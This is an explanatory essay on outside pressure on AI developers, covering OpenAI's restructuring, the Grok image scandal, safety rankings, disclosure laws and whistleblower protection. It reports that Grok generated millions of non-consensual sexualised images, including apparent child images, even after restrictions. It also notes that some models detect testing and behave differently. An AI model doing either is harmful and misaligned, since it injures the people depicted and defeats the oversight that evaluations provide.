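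OpenAI also had until the end of 2025 to restructure, after which the Japanese investor SoftBank could have cut a planned investment by $10 billion. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and in October both states accepted a revised plan. The table draws on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
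|---|---|---|
| Power to appoint the company's directors | No special power for the nonprofit | Nonprofit alone |
| Directors' duty on safety | At best, to balance the mission against shareholders' interests | To consider only the mission |
| Power to halt a release | None for the nonprofit | Nonprofit's safety committee |
| Nonprofit's stake | About $30 billion, according to press reports | About $130 billion |

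Part of the increase in the value of the nonprofit's stake came from OpenAI's rising valuation. The nonprofit's share of the company rose from somewhere between 9% and 19% to 26%.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can also remove the company's directors, but so can shareholders by a two-thirds vote. If every share carries one vote and the foundation votes its 26% to keep a director, removing that director would take about nine-tenths of the other votes. Shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months, and the foundation chooses the replacements.

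The safety committee can stop a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company to give 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. The state can hire experts to review those changes at the foundation's expense. Senior managers must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. These terms give a public official regular access that newspapers and campaigners lack.

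But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often be supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

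Not For Private Gain points to two more weaknesses. A document that OpenAI has not published apparently defines the committee's powers in more detail. The foundation will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to favour speed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

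The campaigners judged the result much better than the original plan. It is unclear how much credit they deserve. Jennings began her review in October 2024, before OpenAI had published its plan and months before most of the campaigning. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, attributed the changes to discussions with the two states, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The campaign may have strengthened the officials' resolve or given them arguments, but the officials, not the campaigners, had the power to block the deal.

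### Sexualised images from Grok

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok posted the results as public replies, so the victims, reporters and researchers could see them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

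On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. Critics objected that this turned the abuse into a paid service. Over the next few days Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. On 14 January California's attorney general opened another. The same day X said it would stop all users from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothes. The European Commission began formal proceedings later that month.

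The timing suggests that government pressure changed the company's behaviour more than public anger alone did, although X also had to consider advertisers and the app stores. The new limits did not fully work. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the announcement, it still produced many sexualised pictures of people even though the reporters had told it that those people did not consent.

This was close to an ideal case for diffuse scrutiny. The harm was visible, the victims knew what had happened to them, and nobody needed access to xAI's computers to prove it. Many countries already had laws against such images, so regulators didn't have to agree on a new standard. Even so, the pictures spread for about two weeks before X announced serious restrictions. A two-week delay could do much more harm if a model were helping someone plan an attack.

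### A pause that did not happen

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including some of the best-known researchers in the field. No leading developer agreed to the pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched xAI a few months later.

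The letter attracted enormous attention, but it revealed no hidden facts, and no official had the power to order the pause it asked for. A company that paused alone would have lost ground to its rivals. The letter called on governments to step in if the companies would not pause quickly, but no government did. It may still have helped put AI risk on politicians' agendas, though that effect is hard to separate from the effect of the excitement over ChatGPT.

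Three years later, some of the companies moved closer to the idea. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). But they would stop only if well-funded developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. OpenAI paused a large training run in August 2026 after its own tests raised concerns about a model.

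California's SB 1047 also failed. The bill would have required safety plans and yearly outside audits for the most expensive models. It passed the legislature in 2024 with support from many AI researchers and despite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no audit requirement.

OpenAI's exit agreements, its conversion and the Grok images are well known partly because the pressure worked. Complaints that companies ignored and scandals that reporters never heard about seldom become case studies, so the success rate among famous cases is a poor guide to what an employee or campaigner should expect. The cases are more useful for showing what successful pressure had in common. In all three, outsiders had facts they could check, and either the company could fix the problem easily or an official could impose serious consequences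 for refusing.

### Scoring transparency

Rankings put pressure on developers even when there is no scandal. In October 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which ranks developers using 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, such as where their training data came from and how much computing power they used.

The average score was 37 out of 100 for ten developers in 2023, 58 for fourteen developers in May 2024, and about 40 for thirteen in December 2025. The researchers had changed many of the questions by the third edition, and the list of companies changed too, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. Some developers' scores still fell sharply, including Meta's, which dropped from 60 to 31 between the second and third editions.

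The 2024 edition gives the best evidence that a ranking can lead developers to disclose more. The researchers asked developers to submit reports, and the companies that took part disclosed new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 questions. The later decline suggests this openness did not last. The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a developer could score well by describing a dangerous model in detail.

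### Grading safety

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety itself. For its July 2026 edition, it collected public evidence on nine companies until 3 June and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in up to six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance, and the institute averaged their grades. Each expert decided how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators. The table shows the overall grades of companies that appeared in the first edition.

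| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | D | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Since the previous edition, the panel had also gained a member, and the institute had added two indicators, on military use and safety incidents. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are much too large to be explained by grade cutoffs or changes to the panel and indicators.

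No company scored above D+ for its plans to control AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Fortune (2025) reported similarly poor marks in the previous edition.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It could not assess how well companies protect their models from theft, for example, because they rarely disclose what they spend on this. METR found that Anthropic's private risk report was less reassuring than the public one, so a grader who sees only published documents can miss a lot.

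The institute's own views also affect the scores. One indicator gives credit for endorsing a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence. Another gives credit for answering the institute's survey. These are only two of 37 indicators, but a company that disagrees with the institute about policy is at a slight disadvantage.

### Reading the companies' promises

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the narrower question of what AI companies have promised to do about catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave reasons for each of the 780 scores, so a company or a critic could challenge any of them.

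Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Companies would find it hard to argue that these practices were all impractical, since at least one competitor already used each of them.

Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and don't say who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a company has kept its promises. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than for holding companies to account.

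The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. A careful company would score badly if its document was short. Companies could also raise their scores by hiring a good writer without taking more care, much as surgeons improved their published results by avoiding very sick patients. The low scores may also reflect the high standard, since aviation had decades of accidents to learn from.

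The agreement between this study and the Future of Life Institute's index is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the study's team worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that also supplied the institute with its indicators and underlying evidence on safety frameworks. The institute's reviewers gave their own grades, but mistakes by SaferAI could still affect both rankings.

The institute also relied on work by Zach Stein-Perlman, who had run a scorecard called AI Lab Watch. He rated seven companies using public information and described the scores as largely judgment calls. The best company scored 70% for safety research, but none scored above 8% for preparing for models that might scheme against their developers. In September 2025 he announced on the site, without giving a reason, that he was no longer maintaining it and might return to it or hand it to someone else. In his profile on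 another site, he now says he researches donation opportunities.

The scorecard depended on one person, whose work everyone else could use for free. When the institute drew on his record of companies' safety research in 2026, it had to add research published since his last update. An organisation with staff and donors can maintain a ranking for longer, but it also has its own causes to promote.

### Do grades change conduct?

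A bad grade could make it harder for a company to hire researchers or win over regulators. Stelling and colleagues cite research from other settings in which companies responded to public ratings for similar reasons, but the evidence from AI is limited.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the July 2026 index after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated theirs as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so the law explains these changes at least as well as the ranking does. A company that expects a bad grade can also stop cooperating. xAI did not return the survey for this edition, though it had done so for every earlier one.

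The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. A ranking does little to stop companies from weakening their promises when the leading ones all do so. The institute criticised Anthropic for the change, but the company kept its C+ and first place.

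Researchers could measure a ranking's effect by comparing the practices it scores with similar practices it leaves out. If companies improved only on the scored practices, the ranking would be a likely cause, although companies might also be neglecting the others.

### What the law forces into the open

Disclosure laws don't depend on a company's goodwill. The table compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice.

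| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| What the public can read | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Summaries, where they are needed to reduce risk |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents to officials | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
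| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Europe's rules give officials more information than the two American laws do, but give the public less. Companies that sign the European code's safety chapter send the European AI Office their full framework and a detailed report on each of their most powerful models. Officials can then ask questions that a reader of the public summary would not think to ask, but outsiders have to trust them to do so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, although the underlying law still applies to it.

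Fines are much larger in Europe than in California. A company with yearly sales of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion in Europe. In California, a $1 million fine is less than a millionth of Anthropic's value at its stock market listing, so a company has more to fear there from bad publicity or a lawsuit.

SB 53 lets the state's attorney general fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. By writing "we may consider pausing" instead of "we will pause", a developer can avoid the risk of a fine if it carries on. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

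In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work by themselves for long periods. The law had given a small outside group enough information to make a specific accusation, but the group could not settle the dispute, and only the attorney general can bring a case for a fine.

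California's law could also miss some powerful models, because it covers only those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer could learn to build an equally capable model with less computing power, and that model could fall below the threshold. Federal politics also threatens the law, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation.

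Disclosure has limits even when everyone obeys the law. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI. One case is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its owner keeps the method secret, but a statistician could assess it if it were published. The most advanced models are harder to assess, because some can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. A company could then honestly publish a reassuring result that was wrong. Rost's ratings of the six cases are one person's judgment, and Rost accepts that six cases can't separate the effect of more capable AI from the effect of weaker institutions.

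### Protection for employees who speak

Published documents are more useful if somebody inside the company can say when they are misleading. SB 53 bans developers from punishing certain employees who tell the attorney general, federal officials or managers with the power to act about a serious danger. It also bans contracts that prevent such reports. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally and update them every month on the response.

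The protection covers only people whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a hidden test result might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. New York's legislators dropped a whistleblower section from the RAISE Act, but the state's labour law already protects current and former employees and many contractors who report a substantial danger to public health or safety. In Europe, people who report violations of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026, and the AI Office runs a channel for confidential reports.

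These laws mostly protect people who go to a manager or an official rather than straight to a newspaper. European law protects public disclosure in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. The former employees who exposed OpenAI's exit agreements went to a reporter and got a result within a week. An employee who went to an official instead might be safer but would have to rely on that official to understand the evidence and act on it.

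None of the three laws offers a reward like those that seem to have encouraged employees to expose health care fraud in the United States. An AI researcher may own shares worth millions of dollars that would lose value if the company had to withdraw its best model, and a law that protects the researcher's job does not cover that loss.
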